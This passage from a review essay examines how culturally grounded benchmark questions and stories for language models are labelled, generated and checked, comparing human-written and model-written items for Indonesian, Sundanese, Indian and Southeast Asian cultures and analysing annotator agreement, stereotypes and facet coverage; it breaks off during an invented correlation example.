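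The human labels have a weakness as well. Three annotators saw each norm with a proposed label, and the researchers kept the norm if at least two agreed with the label. They dropped 1,022 of 4,345 candidates. By the paper's own coding of the votes, at least two of the three annotators preferred the opposite label for every dropped norm, because three votes on two labels always produce a majority. The researchers nevertheless describe these norms as cases the annotators could not resolve. Many of them concerned hospitality, respect for family or religious food rules, where a widely shared value takes a local form.

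Of the norms that remained, 97.4% had unanimous votes. When two annotators labelled 100 norms without seeing a suggested label, their agreement was 0.78, measured by a two-person version of kappa. The two figures measure different things, and the first excludes the rejected norms, but seeing a suggested label probably also raised agreement.

### Majority vote or a record of every vote

Most teams treat the most popular answer as correct. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a competition on everyday knowledge, does this for its multiple-choice questions. Its annotators also flagged for removal any question with more than one correct option. AlKhamissi and colleagues name six other datasets that use majority votes, including NormAd and Social Chemistry 101. They object that majority voting treats disagreement as noise when it is a normal part of cultural life.

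The objection hardly matters for some questions. *Macaron* (2026) is a set of human-written reasoning questions about 20 cultures, each checked by three native speakers. All three chose the same answer on 87.0% of the questions for South Africa, the lowest share, and 94.8% for China, the highest. These are raw percentages, so they can't be compared directly with a kappa, but they suggest that native speakers usually agree on well-written questions with a definite answer.

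Other questions have several good answers. Both chopsticks and spoons, for example, are correct answers to a question about which utensils Chinese people use every day. Chiu and colleagues therefore let their annotators choose more than one option, and counted an option as correct if at least four of five annotators chose it. The models' accuracy was 19.8% lower on questions with several correct options than on those with one, which Chiu and colleagues attribute to a tendency to choose a single option. Deleting such questions, as in the competition, would hide this weakness. But Chiu and colleagues also dropped every question on which no option got four votes, which left 1,227 of 2,486. The questions they removed presumably include many about customs on which people in the same country differ.

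Judgements about behaviour are the hardest to reduce to one label. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States short scenarios in which a custom conflicts with a personal preference. In one of the dataset's scenarios, a diner in an American restaurant can tip 15% to 20% or just round up the bill. Participants said what they would do and what would be socially appropriate. They agreed least with one another about scenarios set in their own country.

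This finding makes kappa harder to use as a measure of quality. Foreign annotators might agree easily on what Indians do because they all know the same simplified version, while Indian annotators might disagree because they know the exceptions. High agreement is reassuring only if the annotators come from the culture, and even then it may mean the question is too easy to be useful.

Borah and colleagues also found that models could often match the majority's choice without matching how divided people were. The highest correlation between the models' uncertainty and people's was only 0.24. A test that stores only the majority's choice can't detect this failure.

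An average can be as misleading as a majority. For *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native Arabic annotators rated how culturally appropriate models' responses were, from 1 to 5. The 50 most disputed responses each got both a 1 and a 5. These responses aren't typical, but an average of 3 would suggest a mild reaction that many of the annotators did not have.

The alternative is to record how many people chose each answer. The main argument against this is that not every disagreement is cultural. Annotators misread questions, get tired and interpret definitions differently, as the Iranian annotators may have done with Expected and Normal. The resulting distribution includes these disagreements as if they were cultural diversity. It is also harder to use in supervised fine-tuning, which normally needs one good response per question.

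Small panels are a problem for both methods. If a country is evenly split on a yes-or-no question, five people chosen at random will still divide 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 in 37.5% of cases, and a four-of-five rule would then treat the question as settled. If 80% of the population follows a custom, a panel of five will fail to give it four votes about 26% of the time. Open-ended questions, like those in the Indian study, reduce the risk of accidental agreement because they have many more possible answers, but five votes are still too few to estimate how a country divides.

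Even so, there is little reason to discard the individual votes. The team has already paid for them, and anyone can use them to calculate the majority answer, which isn't enough on its own to recover the votes. Liang and colleagues published all three votes for every norm they kept and flagged the 85 with a split vote, so users can leave those out or give them less weight. Annotators could also briefly explain their answers, which would help to distinguish a regional difference from a badly worded question.

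Whether to use the majority answer as the label depends on the question. The right answer to "What is the most common gift for new parents?" is the most popular one, so a majority vote can settle it if enough people vote. "Should a guest bring a gift?" has no single right answer if people in the country are divided. In a test, evaluators can compare a model's answer to that question with the spread of votes. In training data, the response can describe the division, for example by saying that many families expect a gift and others would find it too formal.

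## How model-written questions compare with those written by people

A question can have the right label and still not be worth asking, so researchers need to compare generated questions with ones people wrote on the same subjects to judge their quality. Putri and colleagues set up such a comparison for Indonesian and Sundanese in late 2023, along with a test of adaptation.

### Three sets of questions about Indonesia

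The comparison began with a list of 750 concepts, such as crackers, mountains and harvests, with 150 in each of five categories (culinary, place, culture, history and activity). Twelve native speakers from Java and Bali, six for Indonesian and six for Sundanese, wrote questions about these concepts. Each concept went to two of the six, which gave 1,500 questions per language. The writers used what they already knew and avoided web searches and language models as far as possible. Five other writers then answered each question, and reviewers sent faulty ones back for correction. The final set had 1,498 Indonesian and 1,499 Sundanese questions.

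The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo concepts from the same list, up to five at a time, with instructions in English. For each concept, it wrote a question, five options and an answer directly in Indonesian or Sundanese. After removing duplicates and questions that didn't mention their concept, the researchers had 1,063 questions in Indonesian and 1,183 in Sundanese.

The adapted questions came from CommonsenseQA, which mostly reflects American life. GPT-3.5 Turbo helped pick out about 2,000 questions with a concept, name or place that didn't suit Indonesia. It judged each concept by majority vote over five prompts, one of which asked whether there is snow in West Java. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the selected questions in Indonesian, and Google Translate turned these into Sundanese. The team had first tried adapting the English questions straight into Sundanese, but 90% of a trial batch contained errors.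 For "bald eagle", GPT-4 Turbo made up a bird called *garuda puspa*, literally "eagle flower". Filtering left 1,855 adapted questions per language.

### How many had errors

The researchers checked 158 adapted items and 300 directly generated ones in each language, and counted any mistake, however small. The table also shows the results without typing and capitalisation errors.

| | Indonesian, adapted | Indonesian, direct | Sundanese, adapted | Sundanese, direct |
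|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free questions | 75.32% | 68.67% | 15.19% | 51.00% |
| Same, ignoring typing errors | 79.12% | 85.67% | 22.78% | 67.33% |
| Error-free options | 62.66% | 93.00% | 38.61% | 58.67% |
| Same, ignoring typing errors | 93.67% | 93.67% | 50.00% | 58.67% |

In Indonesian, the two methods do about equally well, apart from slips such as "indonesia" without a capital letter. These slips fully explain why adaptation does much worse on options. Adaptation does better on questions, but the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

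Direct generation did much better than adaptation in Sundanese. The gap reflects the quality of Google Translate more than the adaptation method, since 41% of the adapted questions had translation errors. But nearly a third of the directly generated Sundanese items had some options in the wrong language, usually Indonesian.

These checks mostly covered language, so an item can pass them and still be dull or have two correct answers, like the one about Balinese dances. The table also has no column for the human writers, because reviewers corrected their questions before anyone could compare error rates. The human writers' early drafts had faults too. One asked which type of restaurant is the most famous in the world, and another asked which cake people serve at Eid, when all the options were correct.

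### Komodos and crackers

GPT-4 Turbo found an acceptable Indonesian concept for 151 of the 158 adapted items, but for 119 of them it just translated the English word or changed it slightly. When a concept needed replacing, the model sometimes found an inventive substitute, such as volcanic ash for snow, but it also reused the same few ideas. For example, it replaced a beaver with a komodo dragon, and it used komodo dragons so often that "komodo" is one of the most common concepts in the adapted set.

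Putri and colleagues suggest that the model had too little knowledge of Indonesia, or that many English concepts have no Indonesian equivalent. The procedure may also have contributed to the repetition. The published prompt contains one question at a time, so GPT-4 Turbo had no record of having already used the komodo many times. A list of concepts already used would be easy to add to the prompt.

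Replacing the nouns also keeps the original question's idea. In one English question by a CommonsenseQA crowdworker, James looks for koalas in the wrong environment, and the options include Siberia. In the version adapted for Indonesia, Budi makes the same mistake with orangutans, and the options include the Sahara.

With direct generation, the concept comes from an Indonesian list, and the difference lies in what each author does with it.

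| Concept | GPT-4 Turbo's question (answer) | A human writer's question (answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Crackers | What is the main ingredient of crackers? (tapioca flour) | What are *rambak* crackers made of? (animal skin) |
| Harvest | What do people usually do when the harvest season arrives? (pick the crops) | What do villagers do after a successful harvest? (hold a *syukuran*, a thanksgiving gathering) |
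| Era | Which era began with the end of the Cold War and the collapse of the Soviet Union? (the post-Cold War era) | How long did the New Order, Suharto's government, last? (32 years) |
| Mountain | Where are mountains usually found? (in the highlands) | What is the highest mountain in Indonesia? (Jaya Wijaya) |

Someone who has never been to Indonesia could answer most of GPT-4 Turbo's questions, and the one about the Cold War nearly contains its own answer. The questions written by people need local knowledge, except the one about the highest mountain, which could be answered from a school atlas. These examples illustrate the difference, but they can't establish how common it is, because the researchers selected them and nobody rated the two full sets for depth.

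The instructions were also different. The researchers asked the human writers to prioritize daily life and Indonesian or Sundanese culture, and to draw on their own backgrounds. They asked GPT-4 Turbo only for "commonsense" questions on a given topic in a given language, and a question about what crackers are made of fits that request. Asking for local varieties might have produced a question about *rambak* crackers, but the researchers didn't try this, so some of the gap may be due to the prompt.

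The study's figures for vocabulary overlap are inconsistent. The human questions contain 8,596 different words and GPT-4 Turbo's contain 6,677. According to the paper, 39.75% of the human writers' words and 65.48% of the model's appear in both sets. Both percentages should give the same number of shared words, but they give about 3,417 and 4,372. At least one of the figures must be wrong or rest on a different count, so the overlap is unusable.

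The totals are also hard to compare, because the human set has a third more questions, and more text nearly always contains more distinct words. Still, the human writers used some terms that GPT-4 Turbo did not, such as *cimol*, a street snack made from tapioca flour, and *kalis*, which describes dough that is kneaded and ready to use.

### Why models score higher on model-written questions

Putri and colleagues gave both sets to 12 models, and most scored higher on GPT-4 Turbo's questions. The gap was especially clear for MistralOrca, a small model trained mainly on English, and tended to be narrower for stronger models such as GPT-4.

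There are at least three likely reasons. First, GPT-4 Turbo asked about more general topics, which plenty of text covers, including text in English. Second, its wrong answers may have been less tempting. The human writers had to include a wrong answer that a reader could mistake for the right one, but the prompt didn't require this. For example, the alternatives to picking crops at harvest time include going on holiday and shopping. Third, GPT-4 Turbo also labeled the correct answers, so a model that learned from similar text may share its mistakes and be marked correct for them, especially when a model is tested on questions it wrote. The 2025 paper *Silencer* is about this kind of self-bias.

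The Indonesian study doesn't separate these reasons, but research on other subjects suggests that shared mistakes are not the whole explanation. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) compared two English reading tests, CondaQA and DROP, with versions written by models. The researchers had people answer the generated questions and kept only the valid ones on which at least two-thirds agreed. Models still scored higher on the generated versions, with one exception. Dropping the disputed questions may have removed some difficult ones, but the generator's own labels can't have caused the gap.

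A high score on a model-written test therefore mainly shows that a model has the knowledge the generator put into its questions. Since MistralOrca benefited so clearly, such a test may also inflate the scores of the models least suited to Indonesia.

Multiple-choice options make even human-written questions easier. GPT-4 Turbo got about 90% of the human-written Indonesian questions right with options, but only 75% of a sample of 100 without them. Most of its wrong answers were too general. Asked in Indonesian which dishes people eat with chopsticks, it listed sushi and ramen but left out *mie ayam*, a common Indonesian noodle dish. This error is partly due to the question's wording, which doesn't mention Indonesia.

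The main argument for model-written tests is that they are cheap to produce and still useful. Many open models did poorly even on the questions GPT-4 Turbo wrote. Putri and colleagues argue that a local model that matched GPT-4 in Sundanese would be a real achievement, and that a test is worth having even if it can detect only that.

How well such tests rank models is less certain. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) found that models' scores on generated and human-written questions correlated reasonably well, though some generators wrote overly detailed questions, which raised the scores of smaller models. But in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, the generated version of CondaQA ranked the models differently from the original. Neither study is about culture. A generated test can probably distinguish a strong model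 from a weak one, but is a poor way to choose between two similar ones. Putri and colleagues recommend also reporting scores on human-written questions, which is sensible wherever such questions exist.

### The gap with newer models

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Cartography*, tested whether people's contributions are still harder for newer models, comparing answers rather than questions. For a fixed list of questions about social norms in Indonesia and Nigeria, GPT-3.5 Turbo suggested answers, and local people scored them and then added their own. In a separate task, the same people could also change the questions. The table shows the share of the recorded answers that two models could produce within 100 answers (recall).

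| Who wrote the answers | DeepSeek R1, Indonesia | DeepSeek R1, Nigeria | GPT-4o, Indonesia | GPT-4o, Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 98% | 87% | 86% |
| People, fixed questions | 91% | 92% | 75% | 83% |
| People, questions they could change | 85% | 82% | 66% | 70% |

The knowledge of DeepSeek R1, released in 2025, covered practically everything that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written and somewhat less of what people wrote. The method widened this gap, because the annotators saw the model's four top answers before adding theirs, and the researchers encouraged them to think of things outside an AI's knowledge. A person who would have given the same answer as the model had to come up with something else. Even so, GPT-4o's scores for Nigeria differ by only three points between the first two rows.

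### Stories in Javanese and Sundanese

Pranida, Genadi and Koto (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Culturally Nuanced Commonsense Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages*, got a result more favourable to the models. Each item is a four-sentence story followed by a right and a wrong ending. Six models each wrote 1,000 stories in Javanese and 1,000 in Sundanese. Native speakers wrote 600 in each language on the same 12 topics, such as weddings, food and farming. For a third set, Google Translate translated existing Indonesian stories, and native speakers corrected the language and replaced names, buildings and food with local ones.

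Two native speakers then judged 50 stories of each kind per language. The table gives the percentage that both accepted as correct, followed by the percentage that both considered culturally relevant.

| Author | Sundanese | Javanese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80 / 96 | 96 / 68 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86 / 92 | 92 / 74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56 / 70 | 54 / 44 |
| Google Translate, edited by people | 100 / 14 | 100 / 18 |
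| Native speakers | 100 / 96 | 100 / 66 |

GPT-4o and Claude did about as well as the native speakers on relevance. This doesn't contradict the cracker example, because a yes-or-no question about relevance can't measure depth. A story about a famous dish gets the same mark as one about a custom that only local people know. GPT-4o and Claude also had more help than GPT-4 Turbo, because each of their prompts contained five example stories with local details. These examples may partly explain their good results, and adding them to other prompts would be easy.

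One in five of GPT-4o's Sundanese stories failed on correctness, while all of the native speakers' stories passed. The native speakers' score is slightly inflated, because a colleague had already tried to pick the right ending for each of their stories, and the researchers discarded those the colleague got wrong. Nobody had screened the models' stories this way.

The translated stories were correct but rarely relevant, even after people had replaced the names and food. They share this weakness with the question about Budi and the orangutans.

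Pranida and colleagues also compared vocabulary using the moving-average type-token ratio, which allows for sets of different sizes. It is the share of different words within a short stretch of text, averaged over all such stretches. GPT-4o scored 0.82 in Sundanese and 0.80 in Javanese, compared with 0.84 and 0.80 for the native speakers. People may write with a wider vocabulary, but the difference here is slight. However, the models used few forms of address, keeping to *Pak* and *Bu* (roughly "Mr" and "Mrs") and their variants.

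The stories were also useful for training. XLM-R, a small multilingual model, chose the right ending 72.7% of the time after training on GPT-4o's stories and 69.4% after training on translated ones. Guessing would give 50%. Some of this lead probably comes from shared topics, because the models worked from the same list as the native speakers who wrote much of the test. On the translated part of the test, translated training stories did as well or better. The researchers had no training set written by native speakers, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on people's stories would have worked better.

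### A 2026 generator

*SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to write items about eight Southeast Asian countries. GPT-5.2 is much newer than GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which are both from 2024. Each item has two statements and a label for whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or could be true or false. In one item, the first statement is that Dan bought a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall, and the second is that he bought a bedding item. The label is "contradiction", because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian.

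GPT-5.2 produced 23,712 items from 7,904 Wikipedia topics. The researchers then used two simple programs to label them. One used only which words appeared, and the other was DeBERTa-v3, a small language model that the researchers assumed had little knowledge of Southeast Asia. They kept only the items that both programs mislabeled, which left 492, or 2.07%. If both programs had chosen labels at random, about 44% would have remained. So nearly all of the first drafts could be solved from clues in the wording or by ordinary reasoning. The 2.07% figure may somewhat understate the quality of GPT-5.2's items, because the researchers trained the word-based program on those items and don't mention testing it on separate ones.

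GPT-5.2 rewrote the failed items over three more rounds. The final dataset has 717 of these rewritten items, called the hard set, and 1,443 from the first round, called the normal set. The normal set has nearly three times as many items as passed, apparently because the team also kept the other items that shared a first statement with a passing one. The table shows F1 scores in the local languages.

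| Model | Normal set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89.90 | 78.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.54 | 81.75 |
| Average of 17 models | 81.89 | 70.29 |

Filtering and rewriting made the items harder, but some of the difficulty may come from debatable labels. In a published example from the hard set, a customer at a Thai street cart asks for extra "crunchy greens" and ginger with grilled food. The second statement, that the customer asks for extra cabbage and ginger, is labeled as following from the first. Cabbage is the usual accompaniment, but the customer could have meant another vegetable. A model that cautiously answers "could be true or false" is marked wrong. Chomphooyod and colleagues found that this was one model's most common wrong answer.

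Native speakers reviewed the dataset, changed 8.89% of the labels and flagged 1.48% of the items for other problems. Even a strong 2026 model made enough label errors to need human checking. The review was also uneven, with eight people checking the Thai items but only one checking all 331 Filipino items.

The reviewers' average score for cultural relevance rose from 4.15 out of 5 in a pilot to about 4.5 in the final set. On their scale, a 5 meant something iconic and unique to the region, such as pad thai or the Petronas Towers, and a 3 meant an ordinary part of life there, such as a local mosque. A higher score may therefore mean the items contain more landmarks and famous dishes.

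*SEA-NLI* has no items written by people, so it can't show whether GPT-5.2's items now match human-written ones in depth. *Culture Cartography* retested the score gap with 2025 models answering, but the model-written questions came from GPT-3.5 Turbo. None of these teams gave a model from 2025 or 2026 the same list of concepts as native writers, so it is still unknown whether such a model would ask about *rambak* crackers. The obvious way to find out would be to repeat the Indonesian experiment with a newer model.

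### Writing the questions together

People and models can also share the writing. For CulturalBench, Chiu and colleagues had people supply the knowledge and a model help with the wording:

1. A person thinks of a situation from their own life, such as Singaporeans reserving seats with tissue packets.
2. A model turns it into a question with four options, which the person can edit.
3. The person tries the question on another model. The platform suggests ways to make it harder, such as turning it into a negative.
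4. Five people from the country or region vote on the finished question, under the four-of-five rule already described.

This process started with more than 3,600 questions, of which 1,696 remain in the 2025 version of the dataset. The first version had 1,227. Nobody gave the writers a list of topics, and their interests varied. Food accounted for 38.9% of the questions about Italy (only 14 questions), and religion for 23.8% of those about Israel (only 10). A fixed list with equal numbers per topic would have hidden this difference.

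The questions are fairly easy for models as multiple choice, where OpenAI's o1 got 89.6% right. They are difficult when a model has to judge each of the four options true or false and gets credit only if all four judgements are correct. In that format, o1 scored 61.4%. Both formats require the same knowledge, so the format accounts for the 28-point drop. People scored 92.4%, which is probably a little high because the team had removed the questions that people disagreed on.

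Trying each question on a model also has a drawback. It favors whatever makes that model fail, which can include negatives that add no cultural knowledge. The vote in step 4 removes questions that confuse people, but not those that are merely tricky.

Each question in CulturalBench starts with a person's idea, whereas in *Culture Cartography* a model suggests questions and answers first. Ziems and colleagues' tool shows these suggestions as a branching tree, and the annotator can edit, delete or replace any of them. In one example, the model generated a question about customs for presenting Christmas gifts in Indonesian culture. The annotator, a Muslim from Java, changed "Christmas" to "Idul Fitri", the festival at the end of Ramadan, and "Indonesian" to "Javanese". The answers could then cover *salam tempel*, the new banknotes that older relatives give to children in envelopes, which would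 not have fit the original question about Christmas.

The tool also highlights answers that the model rates as unlikely to be correct, so that people can focus on where the model is weakest. The answers people wrote this way were the hardest for other models to produce (see the last row of the table on Indonesia and Nigeria). Training on the data raised Llama models' accuracy on other cultural tests by up to 19.2%. However, annotators earned a bonus based on how much text they changed, which may have encouraged some unnecessary rewriting.

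The two methods also differ in where the topics come from. The trees in *Culture Cartography* start from subjects such as gifts and weddings, which the researchers derived from a list of things found in all human societies. Annotators can change the starting subject, but the first one they see will never be a custom with no counterpart elsewhere. CulturalBench's writers choose their own subjects, so they can start with such a custom.

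## Stereotypes and the outsider's view in generated content

Most of the evidence on stereotypes in generated text comes from stories and descriptions, because researchers have rarely looked for them in questions. Some of it should apply to questions too, since both tasks require a subject and an imagined reader. A generator that starts a story about Chennai with a cup of filter coffee can draw on the same associations when it writes a quiz about the city. The error rates carry over less well, because a thousand-word story can contain dozens of cultural details and several plot holes, while a question may contain a single detail. But a question also has a label, which turns a loose association into the answer that others have to match.

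### "Traditional" clothes and a soup with an explanation

For *CULTURE-GEN*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had three models that are now long out of date (GPT-4, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B) complete sentences about an imaginary neighbour, such as "My neighbor is Algerian. For dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". They used 110 nationalities and eight subjects, including music, exercise, clothing and the picture on the front door, and collected 100 completions for every combination.

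The researchers looked for two signs that a model treats a culture as foreign. One is the word "traditional" or the name of the culture, as in "traditional Algerian cuisine". The other is an explanation in brackets that an Algerian reader would not need, as in "harira (a rich lentil soup)".

According to the paper, "traditional" appears in up to 30% of Llama 2's completions about Asian, Eastern European and African-Islamic countries, and in almost 100% of GPT-4's. But the count includes any completion that names the culture, so "Algerian food" would count. The figure near 100% also seems to come from the clothing results, not from all eight subjects.

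Naming the nationality in the prompt suggests an outsider's view. Someone in Algiers would hardly mention that a neighbour is Algerian, so the sentence sounds like the start of a description of an immigrant, written in English for people who may not know the food. When the prompt left out the nationality, at most 2 in 100 completions contained "traditional" or a culture's name, except for GPT-4's completions about food, where 10 in 100 did. The comparison is a little unfair, because a prompt without a nationality gives the model no name to repeat.

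Comparing countries is more informative, since every country got the same sentence. Completions about English-speaking, Nordic and Latin American countries had the fewest signs of foreignness, and those about the Middle East and Central Asia had some of the most. Latin America is in the first group and Eastern Europe is closer to the second, so the division isn't simply between the West and everywhere else. Completions about East Asian cultures often included the word "traditional" or the culture's name but few explanations in brackets, perhaps because the models treated sushi and kimchi as familiar to any reader.

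Both habits would cause problems in a test. "Traditional clothing" is useless as a label because it doesn't name a garment, and Li and colleagues discarded phrases like it when collecting the things models associate with each culture. An explanation in brackets can give away the answer or make one option in a multiple-choice question stand out.

### One story for 193 nationalities

A text can avoid the word "traditional" and still be generic. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a story about a boy who gets too much change in a shop and returns it. In the American version, Mark stops for coffee in Chicago after baseball practice. In the Indian one, Biren stops for tea in Bangalore after cricket. The plot is the same and only the nouns differ, as in the question about Budi and the orangutans that GPT-4 Turbo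 adapted from English. The alternative is a story that depends on its setting, such as one about an auto-rickshaw driver in Mumbai who is nearly home after a long night when he finds a passenger's bag and turns back.

To find out which kind models write, the researchers had five models write children's stories on 125 topics for 193 nationalities, with five versions of each. They trained a classifier to identify the nationality from the text, and it was almost always right, with an F1 score of 0.968 on GPT-4o Mini's stories. They then ranked the words by how closely each was tied to one nationality and deleted them, starting from the top. For GPT-4o Mini, the classifier did no better than chance once the top 11% of words were gone. For the other models, this required deleting between 9% and 17% of the vocabulary.

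This result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers trained the program on complete stories, where names and places are the easiest clues, and didn't retrain it on the shortened ones. A program that relies on names like "Liwei" and "Arjun" will fail once those names are removed, even if the plots differ.

Their second measure, the share of four-word sequences that two stories on the same topic have in common, avoids this problem. After the deletions, two GPT-4o Mini stories for different nationalities shared about 2.1% of their sequences, and two for the same nationality shared 2.5%. Both figures are low, so the model wasn't filling in a fixed text. But a story for a Brazilian child shared almost as much wording with one for a Japanese child as with another for a Brazilian child. Phrases like "there lived a young boy named" appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities. Shared wording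 is only a rough guide to shared plots, which the researchers didn't compare directly.

Bhatt and colleagues also checked the deleted words against SeeGULL, the collection of stereotypes that Jha and colleagues generated from a hundred seeds. Few matched. For GPT-4o Mini, the highest shares were 1.9% for Australia and 1.3% for the United States. In 19 countries, mostly in Africa and West Asia, the matching words were offensive on average.

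That last finding may rest on very little data. Three raters scored each stereotype for offensiveness, and the ten highest country averages are all multiples of one third, such as 3.667 for Tunisia and Syria. Averaging three people's scores for one word would produce this pattern, so a country's place on the list may depend on a single word.

Models can also make societies look too similar. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted differences between 90 societies that were, on average, less than half as large as the real ones. They were best at predicting which societies object to kissing and flirting. Together with the stories, this suggests that generators add plenty of visible local details, such as names, food and sports, but too little variation in what people approve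 of. Generated questions with the same bias would cover topics such as cricket but miss norms such as how to talk to an uncle.

### What readers in India objected to

Counting words can't detect a wrong detail or a scene that would never happen, so in *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) asked people in India to read stories set in their own towns and regions. They began with 24 people at an Indian academic institution, nine in group discussions and 15 individually. The participants marked whatever seemed wrong in English stories by GPT-4, and the researchers sorted the comments into seven kinds of fault.

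| Fault | In the story | A reader's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | A wedding guest wears a *mundavalya*, a Maharashtrian head ornament | Only the bride and groom wear it |
| Unlikely scenario | The streets of Pune are decorated for a wedding | Nobody decorates a city for one couple |
| Cliché | Filter coffee is a staple of every South Indian household | Many people prefer tea |
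| Oversimplification | The floor decoration at a Kolkata wedding is a *rangoli* | The local term is *alpana* |
| Factual error | A boy rides a camel into the desert at the edge of Jodhpur | There is no desert there |
| Linguistic error | An aunt is called *phuphaji* | The word means an uncle |
| Logical error | A conductor on a school bus sells a ticket | School buses don't have tickets |

Clichés are the hardest of these to catch by checking facts, because the details can be accurate. Kathakali is a real dance form from Kerala, but it takes such specialised training that a school is unlikely to have a casual Kathakali group. One reader wondered why a story kept mentioning jasmine, and another said of the stories, "I would say the writer is not from India".

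To measure how common the faults were, the researchers then recruited 108 people from 71 places, who each read five stories in English or one of 13 Indian languages. The stories came from six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Readers found at least one fault in 88% of the stories and an average of 5.42 per story, or about one every five sentences.

Many of these faults were not cultural. Linguistic errors dominated in the Indian languages. Cultural inaccuracies were the most common fault in English, but even there they averaged only 0.8 per story. The average was 0.4 in the languages with the least text online, but those stories also contained fewer cultural details that could be wrong.

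The same trade-off appears between models. Stories by Llama 3.3 70B had the fewest faults, 3.5 on average, but also the fewest cultural details, about 46. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stories had 3.9 faults and 87 details, and readers found them the easiest to relate to. A team that judges a generator only by its errors may therefore choose one that includes few cultural details. For question generation, that would mean correct questions with little cultural content.

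The 88% figure warrants caution for three reasons. Each reader got their own set of stories, so nobody can tell how often a second person from the same town would have agreed. Readers also had no human-written stories to mark for comparison, and people asked to look for faults will find some in almost anything. Finally, some prompts encouraged the outsider's view. Of the four printed in the paper, one is for a story about a tourist who visits a local family and learns about unfamiliar traditions, and another is for a story about a teenager who has lost touch with their cultural roots and gets a school project about a legendary hero.

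### Did the models know better?

A model may put a wedding ornament on a guest because it lacks the information about who wears one, or because it has the information but doesn't use it. To distinguish these causes, Bhagat and colleagues turned the readers' objections into questions. GPT-4.1 drafted the questions, and 61 people corrected or rejected them, leaving 568 in English and 1,115 in Indian languages. One question is where in Manipur the statue of Paona Brajabashi stands, included because a story had put it in the wrong place.

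The six models answered an average of 77% of questions correctly in English and 60% in the Indian languages. On English questions based on mistakes in a model's own stories, the average was about 76%, with GPT-4.1 at 75.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 78.0%. So the models could usually answer a direct question about a fact that their own story had got wrong.

These figures somewhat overstate what the models know. About 43% of the English questions were true-or-false or multiple-choice, so guessing would earn some points. A few tested a different skill, such as identifying which of two sentences contains a cliché. A question also draws attention to the detail that matters. Asking which of three dishes people in Odisha don't usually serve at weddings tells the model that one of them doesn't belong, while a request for a wedding story gives no such hint.

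Even with a generous allowance for guessing, lack of knowledge can't explain all the mistakes. Writing a question falls somewhere between the two tasks, because it focuses on one fact but also involves choosing that fact and making up the wrong options. The generator may well record a label that differs from the answer it would give if asked the question separately, which is easy to test. This test won't help with clichés, since a generator asked about South Indian coffee will confirm that people drink it.

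### What people name and what models describe

The readers in India could judge only the text they were shown. *Cultural Authenticity*, by researchers at Google, starts instead from people's answers to an open survey question about which "cultural artifacts, practices or other attributes" they consider most important in their culture. The answers come from *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 5,629 people in 13 countries between September 2024 and January 2025. *Cultural Authenticity* uses nine of those countries, with about 4,100 respondents.

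Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the answers into 11 facets of culture and a category for anything else. The table shows each facet's average share and the countries with the highest and lowest shares.

| Facet | Average share | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and physical spaces | 45.2% | Brazil, 31.7% | Japan, 55.6% |
| Social practices and customs | 14.2% | Italy, 6.6% | Indonesia, 21.3% |
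| Food | 7.2% | India, 1.4% | France, 14.3% |
| Values, norms, beliefs and morality | 6.7% | Mexico, 2.0% | Brazil, 11.6% |
| Communication | 6.2% | India, 0.6% | South Korea, 13.7% |
| Performance and art | 5.9% | Japan, 2.2% | Italy, 12.1% |
| Important figures | 3.4% | India, 1.2% | South Korea, 6.7% |
| Religious rituals | 3.4% | South Korea, 0.8% | India, 9.9% |
| Events | 2.9% | South Korea, 0.2% | Brazil, 7.5% |
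| Fashion | 1.5% | Brazil, 0% | Indonesia, 6.2% |
| Sport | 0.5% | Several countries, 0% | Brazil, 2.4% |

The researchers ran 85 prompts about each country five times each on Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which produced 425 responses per country from each model. Gemini 2.5 Pro then listed the facets each response mentioned. The researchers converted the mention counts into shares, so that each country had one distribution from its people and one from each model to compare.

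They measured how well the two distributions matched, then plotted the match against each country's cultural distance from the United States, an existing measure based on survey answers. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the match got worse as the distance grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no significant trend. The match was best for GPT-4o in France, Italy and Mexico, best for Gemini in the other six countries, and consistently worst for Claude.

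Part of any such trend could come from the survey answers themselves. One measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when two distributions have the same proportions. A description that gave all 11 facets equal weight would score 0.71 for Brazil and 0.50 for Japan, because the Japanese answers are more concentrated on architecture. However, all three models were compared with the same answers, so this can't explain why two of them show the trend and Gemini doesn't. The result is worth taking seriously, though it rests on nine countries and on models that newer ones have replaced.

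### A correlation of 0.97

The study defined a model's error for each country and facet as the model's share minus the people's share. The errors of any two models had a correlation between 0.968 and 0.977, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly. The paper concludes that the models share a bias from their training and that switching between them would hardly help.

A correlation that high would appear even if the models had little in common, because both models' errors are calculated from the same human baseline. In an invented example with only three facets, people concentrate on architecture, while both models cover all three almost evenly.

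| | Architecture | Customs | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Model A | 36% | 34% | 30% |
| Model B | 30% | 34% | 36% |
| Error of model A | −34 | +14 | +20 |
| Error of model B | −40 | +14 | +26 |

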